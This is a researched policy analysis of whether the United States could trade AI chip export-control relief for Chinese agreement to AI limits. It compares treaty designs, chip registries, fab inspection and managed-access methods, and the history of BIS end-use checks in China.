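Article VI of the institute's draft treaty would let members sell AI chips and chipmaking tools to one another but not to outsiders. Members would normally approve chip sales, but there would be no presumption of approval for tools, because a country that left the treaty could go on making chips with them for years. Outsiders could still rent chips located in member countries, where monitors would check for banned training. The institute would consider ending those rentals too if necessary. If members cannot monitor production or stop smuggling, its fallback is to ban the manufacture of new AI chips.

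Joining would open most of the chip market to China at once, although Washington could keep refusing it EUV scanners because Article VI leaves tool sales to each exporter's judgement. In return, China and the United States would both accept a training limit far below the scale of current frontier training. This limit would reduce the value of the relief, since a member could buy many more chips but could use them only to run existing models or train small ones.

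Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up America's technological lead and might leak sensitive information through inspections. They consider both less serious than the danger of a race to superintelligence. They accept that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, so they propose to start with confidence-building and transparency measures and add the limits later.

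Political support for a halt is still weak. In September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States could not impose a moratorium on AI development without losing its edge to China, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in China's state-run Global Times. Qi reported that Bessent also stressed staying ahead. The Chinese experts Qi interviewed thought Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China.

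#### The Secure Chips Agreement

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) starts from the existing export controls instead. His model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members may not export nuclear material to states that fail to meet the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A new International AI Agency would set equivalent safeguards for frontier AI, and members of a Secure Chips Agreement would sell large quantities of the best chips only to states that met them. Compliant states could keep training frontier systems under regulation, whereas the institute's treaty would forbid such training.

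Belfield would build the agreement in four phases:

1. The United States and its allies give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its transfers in a chip registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to begin.
2. Suppliers record who is responsible for each chip at every stage, and auditors make random checks.
3. Manufacturers build security features into the chips. These might confirm a chip's location, or limit how fast it exchanges data with others so that nobody can connect thousands of them for training.
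4. Members withhold the best chips from states that do not accept the agency's safeguards.

The allies could complete the first three phases without China, and would have reason to anyway, because the same measures would help them catch smugglers. Belfield thinks the agency would probably also start without China, because of general hostility between the two powers, Chinese anger at the controls and Western fears of espionage. China could qualify later by accepting the safeguards.

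Belfield discusses several objections. Excluding countries encourages them to smuggle chips or make their own, but he replies that the existing controls already do this. A system that lets only some countries buy the best chips will seem unfair, as the NPT does, and buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. China might see the agreement as another hostile act. He answers that the controls in place in 2024 cut China off completely, while his agreement would at least give it a way to regain access.

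That answer has become weaker. China can now buy H200s without joining anything, so membership would have to offer something better. Belfield also judged in 2024 that China was years, perhaps decades, from making advanced chips without foreign suppliers. Chiu's finding about Chinese scanners suggests Belfield was right not to expect a quick change, but Huawei already makes hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Belfield's best argument for exclusion is that chips become outdated quickly, so a country cannot protect itself for long by stockpiling them.

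The founders' roles also affect what Beijing would accept. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, China would apply to join a group whose rules its rivals had written and whose inspectors would decide whether it complied. The institute's treaty gives China a share in writing the rules, but the treaty can start only once both governments believe that superintelligence is too dangerous to build.

### Controls kept out of the talks

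The remaining design has the fewest steps. The two governments meet regularly, exchange methods for testing AI systems and warn each other about incidents. Washington continues to decide chip licences separately and offers no relief in return for cooperation.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose the most modest version. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, published in July 2026, they suggest that officials exchange technical practices on cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems without negotiating an agreement. They would exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models and rules on open-source AI from the discussion. They also want each delegation to combine senior officials with technical experts, to avoid repeating the mismatch in Geneva.

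Their plan resembles what the Trump administration has said it wants. After Trump and Xi met in May 2026, Bessent said the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking" about keeping powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups (ChinaFile, *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*). In September, Campbell (2026) judged in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a broad agreement to slow AI was unlikely but that the two leaders might cooperate on the most dangerous risks.

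#### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants much more from China while still refusing to trade the controls. He set out three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as possible and with close attention to verification. Amodei hoped that slowing down would give researchers an extra year or two to make AI systems safe.

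Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that the same essay urged Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking tools, and to act against smuggling and the renting of chips abroad. Amodei (2026) restated the position in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that the United States should seek coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He welcomed the incident hotline the two governments had announced in September, and most of his new proposals were for American legislation.

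Amodei sees a purpose for the controls even if China never agrees to anything. The United States can slow down alone only while its lead lasts. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Controls that lengthen the lead would give American companies more time to work on safety, and selling chips to China would shorten the lead. On this view, trading the controls for inspections would replace a protection that the United States can enforce itself with one that depends on China.

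#### Beijing's reply

China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" within two days of its publication. Stan noted that the ministry had treated an executive's personal essay as White House policy. Global Times quoted three Chinese researchers in support of the ministry. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms policy commentator, said Amodei accepted that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation but still sought to restrict its access to chips and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, argued that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe its technology as decisive for national security.

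Xiang's complaint is the most serious because it fits Goldstein and Salib's prediction. They expect China to refuse to slow down while the United States keeps its lead, which is what Amodei asks it to do. Amodei could reply that Beijing has its own reasons to keep AI systems under control and away from terrorists, so it need not receive chips for acting in its own interest.

Events since September support that reply for small steps. That month the two governments agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel without an announced loosening of the controls, though neither measure requires China to show anyone its chips or fabs. China may share testing methods because it benefits from them directly. But admitting inspectors would expose commercial and military secrets, and this design offers China nothing in return.

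### How much the controls are worth in a negotiation

Supporters of payment, threats and membership all assume that the controls give Washington something valuable to bargain with. Many of them conclude that it should loosen the controls only as part of a deal. Belfield argues similarly that keeping and strengthening the controls preserves the option of using them for other purposes later. Washington gave up some of this leverage when it permitted H200 sales for a share of the revenue, because China now has no reason to open its fabs to verification in exchange for the same permission.

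Critics answer that leverage is not enough without trust. The Biden administration did not impose the chip controls to win a mutual slowdown, and the Trump administration has not offered to end them in exchange for one. Beijing therefore has little reason to see the controls as the opening position in a negotiation. Holding out for a deal also makes sense only while the controls still hurt China, so an administration that waits too long may lose its leverage.

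The journalist Sebastian Mallaby argued after visiting China that the controls have already failed, and called for an agreement on AI safety like the American and Soviet agreements on nuclear weapons, according to The Wire China. If he is right, Washington would lose little by offering to relax the controls but should not expect much in return.

Chatham House, a think tank in London, also doubts the controls' value. Its *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) lists several weaknesses. Smugglers reportedly move chips to China through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Developers can improve models with better algorithms as well as more chips, and DeepSeek produced a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors. Countries also benefit from using AI widely, which often requires only small models. Washington's frequent policy changes add to these problems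 because allies cannot plan around them.

Better algorithms help China close the gap with the United States only if American companies do not improve theirs as quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, if American algorithms did not improve, better Chinese algorithms would offset a fivefold American advantage in computing power in about a year and a half, and a seventeenfold advantage in a little over two and a half years. Those are Rhodium Group's two estimates of the American advantage in 2030. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power.

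Better algorithms cause a different problem for the bargain, because they also reduce what inspectors can learn. A chip registry shows how much computing power China has, but the same amount can train a more capable model each year. An agreement based on counting chips would have to lower its limits regularly to stay equally effective.

Chatham House would keep the controls but add others. Governments could set limits on the computing used for training, restrict how people use the most capable models and verify who accesses them through cloud services. A country would find it harder to evade all of these at once. Washington could then also offer China more than chips and tools, such as access to American models and cloud computing. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep model access out of the talks, so they would probably object to that trade too.

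### The designs compared

| Design | Who moves first | What China receives | What happens if talks fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relief as payment | China, by providing a registry or admitting inspectors; Washington then releases an instalment | Chips, parts, servicing or HBM, a little at a time | Further instalments stop; China keeps what it has received |
| Threat to tighten | Washington, by announcing the measures and a deadline | No further tightening, limits on American developers and possibly a chance to catch up | Washington must tighten or back down; China may restrict rare earths again |
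| Membership: draft treaty | The United States and China together, beginning with transparency measures | A seat on the council and normal approval for chip purchases; tools case by case | Existing controls continue, and so does the race |
| Membership: Secure Chips Agreement | The United States and its allies, by setting up a registry | The best chips, once it meets the safeguards | China stays outside and relies on its own chips and smuggled ones |
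| Controls kept out of the talks | Neither side on controls; both share safety information | Testing methods and incident warnings, but no relief | Controls stay as they are, and inspectors have no access |

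## What China would have to open to inspectors

To get export-control relief, China would have to let foreign inspectors check three things: the chip registry, the tools in the fabs, and the fabs and data centres themselves. The registry would be the main record, and inspectors would mostly use the other two to test its accuracy.

Two studies rate verification methods. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reviewed ways for the United States and China to check each other. They rate a method's feasibility "High" if the world basically knows how to do it, and "Medium" if fewer than 200 experts could probably supply the missing technology in a year. They assume governments as determined as Washington was after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they have low confidence in most of their ratings. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in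 *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rated ten checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. They rate a check's effectiveness "High" if even a well-funded evader with links to a state would struggle to get around it. They based their ratings on judgement, not tests.

### The chip registry

China would declare every advanced AI chip on its territory in a registry, and owners would update a chip's entry whenever they sold or moved it. Scher and Thiergart rate a registry High and think governments could set one up in under a year. They prefer tracking chips to tracking data centres because few of the world's tens of thousands of data centres hold AI chips, and developers may soon be able to train one model across many small sites.

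Inspectors would test the registry by picking entries at random and asking to see those chips. If a share *f* of the entries is false, the chance that a sample of *n* chips includes at least one false entry is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. A sample of 59 has a 95 per cent chance of catching a registry in which 5 per cent of entries are false. If only 1 per cent are false, the same chance requires a sample of 299. These numbers barely change with the size of the registry, so 300 checks would be enough for a million chips.

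Checking a building against its list of chips can reveal that listed chips are missing, but it cannot find chips that nobody listed, and China probably has a great many of those. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would power more than a million H100s. The true number of chips is probably lower, because newer models draw more power each.

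A Chinese company that registered smuggled chips would be admitting that it had bought them, and the entry might lead American investigators to its supplier. The registry would therefore probably need an amnesty, perhaps six months in which owners could list any chip without punishment from either government. Washington would dislike pardoning smugglers' customers, but without an amnesty the registry would start out missing hundreds of thousands of chips.

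A cheater could also show inspectors fake servers. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, an American server maker, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme used dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for machines already shipped to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

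Inspectors should therefore check that the equipment runs. A stronger test uses a secret key stored inside each chip. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the signature proves which chip replied. Nvidia's H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect their keys from a capable state. The state might extract a key and load it into a device that impersonates the chip.

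Avellar and Grunewald also suggest random return requests. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send a particular chip to a US embassy, which would check it and send it back. The burden would be small, since data centres already replace faulty chips. One American supercomputing centre with 1,056 Nvidia chips replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. The study rates this method High, but its examples are Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, where an owner who misses the deadline has probably let the chip leave the country. A return would prove less inside China, because a company could take the chip out of a secret data centre there and still deliver it on time.

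### Tool monitoring

Inspectors would monitor the lithography scanners in China's fabs to track how many new chips China makes, which checks on registered chips cannot show. China would declare each scanner's model, serial number, location and condition, and inspectors would compare the list with the delivery records of ASML, Nikon and China's own toolmakers. They would seal idle scanners and fit meters to working ones. The meter would record an exposure each time the scanner prints one layer on one wafer, and a camera at the loading port would provide a second count.

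Inspectors could detect a false declaration in several ways. A scanner declared idle might be drawing power, or the meter readings might not match the machine's own log. The fab might also buy more photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used up in each exposure, than its declared exposures would need.

Tool monitoring would miss a Chinese-made scanner that China never declared, because ASML's records would not show it. Tool monitoring is also the least developed of the three methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates fab inspection and continuous monitoring High, at under a year, but rates tracking tools and parts only Medium, at one to three years, and leaves the details to later work. Avellar and Grunewald's ten checks concern who buys finished chips, where the chips go and how buyers use them, so none of them covers a fab. The small number of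 sites helps, since Scher and Thiergart counted fewer than 20 facilities worldwide that make cutting-edge AI chips.

### Checking registered chips against a fab's output

The scanner meters become useful when inspectors compare them with the registry. The table follows one fab for a month, with invented numbers.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scanner hours | 4 scanners working 500 hours each | 2,000 hours |
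| Exposures | 150 an hour | 300,000 exposures |
| Wafers started | 50 exposures for each wafer | 6,000 wafers |
| Wafers for AI chips | One third, according to the fab | 2,000 wafers |
| Chips started | 60 on each wafer | 120,000 chips |
| Working chips | Declared yield of 40 per cent | 48,000 chips |

The registry should therefore grow by about 48,000 chips, after a delay for packaging and testing. If only 40,000 appeared, the inspectors would ask where the other 8,000 were.

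A fab that cheated carefully would make the totals match by understating its yield. Suppose the real yield is 50 per cent, which gives 60,000 working chips. The fab registers 48,000, reports the other 12,000 as scrap and sends them to a secret data centre. Every meter reading is correct, but the reported yield of 40 per cent is false.

In this example, each percentage point of yield equals 1,200 chips a month. Inspectors who knew the yield only to within five points could not rule out the diversion of 6,000 chips a month, or 72,000 a year. If each chip had half the speed of an H200 and ran at 40 per cent of its top speed, those 72,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 80 days.

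The fab could also lie about what its wafers were for. If it declared 500 AI wafers as phone wafers, it would gain another 12,000 working AI chips at the declared yield. This lie is easier to catch because a scanner prints each layer through a mask that carries the chip's pattern. AI chips are much larger than phone chips, so a record of the masks used would show roughly how many wafers carried each kind.

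Inspectors could catch a fab understating its yield by requiring it to keep its failed chips. If the fab declared 72,000 failures but 12,000 of those were working chips it had diverted, it would have only 60,000 to show. It would have to find another 12,000 failed chips of the same design to fill the gap. Marking each chip with its wafer and its position on that wafer would make that harder.

Inspectors could also check the chip count against deliveries of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If each chip needs six stacks and the fab's customers received 300,000 stacks that month, they could complete at most 50,000 chips. With 48,000 registered, at most 2,000 of the 12,000 diverted chips could have memory. The check would fail if China had a secret HBM stockpile or an undeclared HBM factory.

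### Visits to fabs and data centres

In the fabs, inspectors would check the meters and seals, count the stock and interview employees. In the data centres, they would compare the chips in the racks with an inventory the operator had supplied in advance. They could also measure how much power the chips use. A hall with 10,000 H100s should draw about 13 megawatts, so if it drew 20, the extra 7 could power more than 5,000 undeclared chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that estimating chip numbers from power use is difficult when a building mixes old chips with new ones, or AI chips with ordinary servers.

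Between visits, cameras could watch the racks, and both governments could monitor the gates where equipment enters and leaves. Gate monitoring has a precedent in START, the US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Avellar and Grunewald rate remote video only Medium, partly because AI can now generate convincing live video of a data centre. An auditor can make such fakery harder by asking staff to do something unplanned, such as holding up a code.

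| Method | Feasibility and time needed, from Scher and Thiergart | Effectiveness, from Avellar and Grunewald |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip registry | High, under 1 year | Not rated |
| Counting chips on site | High, under 1 year | High |
| Random return requests | Not rated | High |
| Cameras in data centres | High, under 1 year | Medium |
| Monitored gates | High, under 2 years | Not rated |
| Inspection and monitoring of fabs | High, under 1 year | Not rated |
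| Tracking of tools and parts | Medium, 1–3 years | Not rated |
| Records of each transfer of chips or components | Medium, 1–3 years | Low for similar checks on export documents |

These measures all apply to declared sites. Avellar and Grunewald note that in Iraq in the late 1980s, the IAEA concentrated on declared nuclear facilities and missed a secret weapons programme. The agency later began to consider everything it knew about a country. Scher and Thiergart think an agreement could not rely on searching buildings alone, because it would be too easy to build a secret data centre or hide AI chips among other computers. Satellites can spot a large new building but are unlikely to show whether the computers inside are for AI. A search might still find sites with more than 50,000 chips.

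Inspectors would need the right to visit undeclared sites at short notice, much less than the 24 days allowed in the Iran deal. They would also need informants. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well, but a Chinese engineer who told foreigners about a secret data centre could go to prison. An agreement could require China to protect such people, but inspectors would struggle to check that it did.

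### When inspection reveals too much

The ratings mostly concern technology rather than whether Beijing would accept the methods. Coe and Vaynman (2019) study the equivalent question for weapons in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They argue that monitoring must be thorough enough to deter cheating, but must not reveal so much that the monitoring side would rather exploit what it learned than keep the deal, and that sometimes no level of monitoring can do both.

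Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that watches it. Leaving out the discount for delay, the first state will comply if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches it if it has not yet succeeded. S is the combined value the deal creates for both sides. G is how much better off the cheat would be after succeeding than after getting caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is what a cheat risks losing, since the deal ends if the effort is detected or succeeds. The right side is the expected gain from cheating.

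Suppose λ is 0.3, S is 40, G is 100 and k is 2. Cheating then has an expected gain of 28, and the chance of detection, τ, must be at least 0.57 to deter it. If any monitoring with a τ above 0.4 also exposes secrets that the other side would exploit, no deal is possible, even though both states would prefer one. If G, the value of successful cheating, were only 60, a τ of 0.14 would deter cheating and the two sides could agree.

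Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq between 1990 and 2003. Iraq had suspended its programmes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the palaces where weapons work could have taken place were his homes. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, so a thorough inspection would have put him in danger. Washington took the obstruction as a sign that he had weapons.

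The trade-off is milder when the items inspectors have to count are kept at sites with few other secrets. Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why the Iran deal provided close monitoring of civilian nuclear plants but none of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

By that standard, a chip fab is difficult to inspect. Its process recipes, the settings for exposing, etching and cleaning each layer, would show how SMIC makes advanced chips without EUV scanners. Its customer list would show Washington which companies to blacklist, and may include military orders. Its repair records would probably be the most useful to BIS, because they would show which imported part would stop production if suppliers cut it off. Inspectors admitted in exchange for looser export controls could therefore collect the information needed to tighten them. Coe and Vaynman's argument covers this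 risk even without a war, because they count sanctions among the ways a monitoring state might act against the other.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain in *Dual Use Deception* why dual-use technologies cause particular trouble for inspections. When civilian and military uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely, and when a technology is widely used in both the economy and the armed forces, closer inspection exposes more of both. AI chips have both problems. The same chip can run a shopping assistant or software that plans missile strikes, and one fab can supply both civilian and military customers.

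One objection is that this puts too much weight on monitoring. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals must be open to a deal before it makes sense to ask how they could prove compliance without helping each other's spies. On this view, Beijing might refuse a deal because it did not want the chips enough, but cite its trade secrets as the reason. Its few orders for H200s fit that reading.

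### Managed access

Inspectors could see less and still learn what they need. The best precedent is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of land-based missiles. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". According to Coe and Vaynman, it later asked for access to a single missile factory, with a sensor at the exit that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The Americans knew this would let the Soviets hide some violations, but judged it good enough.

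A fab is better suited than a military base to inspections that limit what inspectors see. Wafers travel between machines in sealed boxes, so inspectors could count the boxes without seeing what happens inside the machines. Staff could cover their screens during visits, and meters could report monthly totals instead of settings.

| Secret | What inspectors need to know | Possible protection | What they would still learn |
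| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Process recipes | Number of exposures and wafers | Meters that report only totals | Average exposures per wafer |
| Imported parts | Which scanners are working | No access to stores or repair records | How often scanners stop |
| Customers | How many AI chips the fab made | Code numbers instead of names | Owners' names, once the chips enter the registry |
| Yield | Working chips per wafer | Inspectors report only whether the totals match | The yield itself |
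| Military orders | Whether a closed line makes AI chips | Counting wafers at the door | Number of military wafers |

Managed access would protect recipes and parts well. Yield would be harder to protect, because the cross-check depends on it. Inspectors could avoid asking for it by counting wafers leaving the fab and finished chips leaving the packaging plant, but anyone with both numbers could work out the yield by dividing one by the other. At most, China could expect the inspectors to keep the figure from Washington.

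The inspectors could not work for Washington. Coe and Vaynman think a third party could in principle remove the trade-off between transparency and security by reporting only whether a state had complied. But both sides would have to trust the third party, and Chinese officials would have good reason to point out that the United States reportedly used the UN inspectors in Iraq for its own spying.

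If China closed a military production line to inspectors, they could still estimate how many AI chips it might hide. If 300 wafers a month went through the line, and all of them secretly carried AI chips like those in the earlier example, China would gain 7,200 working chips a month. A sensor at the exit that reported only whether a wafer carried very large chips would make them harder to hide, as the INF sensor did for missiles. Engineers from both countries would have to design the sensor together for either government to trust it. China could also move its military orders to a separate fab that makes no AI chips, which would be simpler but would give it less flexibility.

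The INF talks also suggest that a government can change its mind about how dangerous inspections are. The Soviet Union resisted them for decades. According to Coe and Vaynman, its political leaders eventually decided that the military was mainly hiding its own waste and incompetence, and that inspections would embarrass the generals without weakening the country. China's leaders could come to a similar view of SMIC's trade secrets. But SMIC has a better case for secrecy than the Soviet generals did, because a poor yield is worth hiding from a rival that is deciding how strict to make its export controls.

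### Tracking built into the chips

Chips that report their own location would reduce the need for visits. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds is at most 200 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light.

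Avellar and Grunewald rate this method High and inexpensive, estimating that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The rating may be too generous for use inside China, because the timing servers would be located there and someone who took control of one could falsify its measurements. Scher and Thiergart, who assume an attacker with the resources of a major state, expect the method to take two to four years.

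On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the "backdoor security risks" of its H20 chip. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to get into a device. The regulator noted that some American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking functions. According to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025), it also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had "mature tracking and location and remote shutdown technologies".

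Xinhua's official account, *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), presented the summons as a measure to protect Chinese users under the country's laws on network security, data security and personal information. The same day, Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors (Fortune, 2025).

The proposal that worried the regulator has advanced since then. Avellar and Grunewald report that in March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. They also report that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing software that estimates a chip's location from response times. Nvidia describes this software as opt-in, so the software does not contradict the company's denial. But a Chinese official who was suspicious in 2025 would probably not be reassured.

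China has not had to respond to a joint system that both governments could examine, so the summons is limited evidence of how it would react to one. The summons was a response to tracking that Washington might impose on its own. The security complaint may also have been partly a way to push buyers towards Huawei. Washington had only just allowed Nvidia to resume H20 sales, as Yicai Global's *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns* noted, and Chinese regulators later told companies not to buy Nvidia's chips at all.

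A registry has to include Huawei's Ascend chips, and the United States would have as little reason to trust a tracking function built by Huawei as China has to trust one built by Nvidia. Scher and Thiergart describe a possible compromise in which engineers seal the AI chip in a tamper-proof box with a small second processor that both governments trust. They estimate that developing this device would take one to two years, and that producing enough of them and fitting them to existing chips would take another year. Some versions could also disable the chip, which the Chinese regulator said it feared. Serial numbers and human inspectors would probably be easier for Beijing to accept in a first agreement.

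### Access to American sites

Beijing would almost certainly ask for inspections in the United States. If the agreement limited AI development in both countries, Beijing would need them for the same reason Washington does. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their results still hold when both states can arm.

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, an August 2026 article, argues that China would have strong incentives to join a slowdown if the United States slowed down first and proposed mutual audits. In the version on AI Frontiers, inspectors would work alongside employees in AI labs and data centres, question them about their projects and examine the hardware. This would put Chinese inspectors inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose research secrets many American officials most want to keep from China.

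China would also want to know how many chips the United States was adding. TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, so inspectors would need figures from Taiwanese fabs. Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory, and Taipei would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors. Nvidia's sales records and TSMC's shipping data could replace some visits if China trusted them. The US armed forces and intelligence agencies would also want an exemption for their computers, as China would for its military line.

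During the INF talks, American officials concluded that they could not accept their own "anytime anywhere" inspection proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into American plants with stealth and radar secrets. The United States would probably reach the same conclusion about a demand for unlimited access to SMIC's fabs once Beijing asked for equal rights at American sites.

Identical inspection rules would reveal more about China than about the United States. American companies publish accounts, and journalists report on where they build data centres, so China can learn a good deal without sending anyone. The United States knows much less about China's fabs. The same imbalance existed in the Cold War, when the United States favoured inspections and the more secretive Soviet Union resisted them. China could reasonably ask for chips or tools to compensate for the additional secrecy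 it would give up.

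## Cases where US licences already depend on checks in China

American officials already visit some Chinese companies that buy US technology, and what they find affects what those companies can import. The visits are much narrower than the inspections an AI agreement would need, but they are the best available evidence of when Beijing will grant access in return for trade, and how much.

### End-use checks

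In an end-use check, a US export control officer visits a foreign buyer. A pre-licence check establishes that the buyer is genuine before anything ships. A post-shipment verification confirms that the buyer still has the goods and is using them as the licence allows.

China long resisted these visits. In 2000 the Commerce Department announced its hundredth check in China, and an official recalled that it had taken more than 15 years to agree on the procedure. Most of the checks were on high-performance computers. Chinese officials continued to obstruct visits until April 2004, when Kenneth Juster, who ran BIS, and Ma Xinhong, China's vice minister of commerce, signed an understanding on how to arrange them. That month BIS also removed a research institute in Guangzhou from its Unverified List, which names foreign buyers that BIS has been unable to check, after completing its visit there,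 according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2004).

*China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004) quotes Juster as saying that the United States could license exports more flexibly to countries that gave its officers access. He added that visits in China were keeping to the agreed schedule and had found no diversions.

The text of the understanding is classified, but the Republican majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) described its main terms. The understanding allows one full-time American officer to carry out checks in China. The officer must request a visit within 180 days of shipment, while the limit in other countries is generally five years. China can refuse any request, and the wait for a visit can exceed 100 days.

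From 2016 to 2021, American officers averaged 55 checks a year in China, against about 4,000 active licences. That is enough to show that diversion is happening but not to find most of it. If buyers were diverting goods under 200 of those licences, BIS would probably visit at least one offender in 55 random checks but miss about 197. With 100 days' notice, some of the offenders it visited could bring the goods back before the check.

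### The 2022 deadlines

By 2022 the visits had largely stopped again. In Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024), the BIS official Kevin Kurland says that China had allowed no checks for more than two years before October 2022. That is probably an overstatement, because BIS cleared nine Chinese companies that October, and seven of them had been added to the Unverified List only in February, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*. BIS must have verified those seven between February and October, when Kurland says there were no checks.

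BIS responded to the delays on 7 October 2022 by setting two deadlines:

1. If the host government has not allowed a check within 60 days of the request, BIS begins adding the company to the Unverified List. Suppliers can then no longer use licence exceptions to ship to it.
2. If another 60 days pass without a check, BIS begins adding the company to the Entity List. Suppliers then need a licence even for many ordinary goods, and BIS often refuses it.

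A company could therefore lose most of its American supplies in just over four months because of something its government did. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) added 31 Chinese organisations the same day. Most were universities, research institutes and makers of optics, lasers or machinery, but the 31 also included the memory-chip maker YMTC and a unit of the toolmaker Naura.

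Within weeks, listed Chinese organisations were asking American officials for checks, Pan reported in the South China Morning Post. BIS completed more than 130 checks in China in the first year.

| Date | Changes to the lists |
| --- | --- |
| 7 October 2022 | 31 Chinese organisations join the Unverified List; 9 leave it |
| 16 December 2022 | 26 Chinese organisations leave it after checks; 9 Russian companies move to the Entity List |
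| 22 August 2023 | 27 more Chinese organisations leave it after checks |
| 19 December 2023 | 13 Chinese organisations join it |

The threat of the Entity List explains the change better than China's pandemic restrictions do. The restrictions may explain some of the earlier delays, but not the timing of the change, because BIS announced the 26 removals on 15 December 2022, only eight days after Beijing lifted most of the restrictions.

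The same threat failed in Russia because its companies had little American trade left to protect. The United States had already imposed sweeping controls on the country over its invasion of Ukraine.

China's cooperation also brought limited benefits. *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), announced that YMTC and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's main builder of lithography scanners, were being added to the Entity List for reasons unrelated to blocked checks. Both had been on the Unverified List. BIS counted 26 Chinese organisations that had passed checks but only 25 that were free of restrictions, so it seems to have moved one of them straight to the harsher Entity List. A Chinese toolmaker could reasonably conclude that admitting inspectors would not protect it.

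Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS, was cautious about the improvement. He said that it was not the first such change of attitude, and that success would depend on how long it lasted (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China*, 2022). BIS also did not always apply its own deadlines. Two Republican House committee chairmen complained in October 2023 that it was granting exemptions (Export Compliance Daily, 2023).

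### Checks that BIS failed to carry out

China was not the only obstacle to these checks. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined the 642 post-shipment checks that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. The number approved each year rose from 62 in 2022 to 238 in 2023, after the new deadlines, then fell to 174 in 2024.

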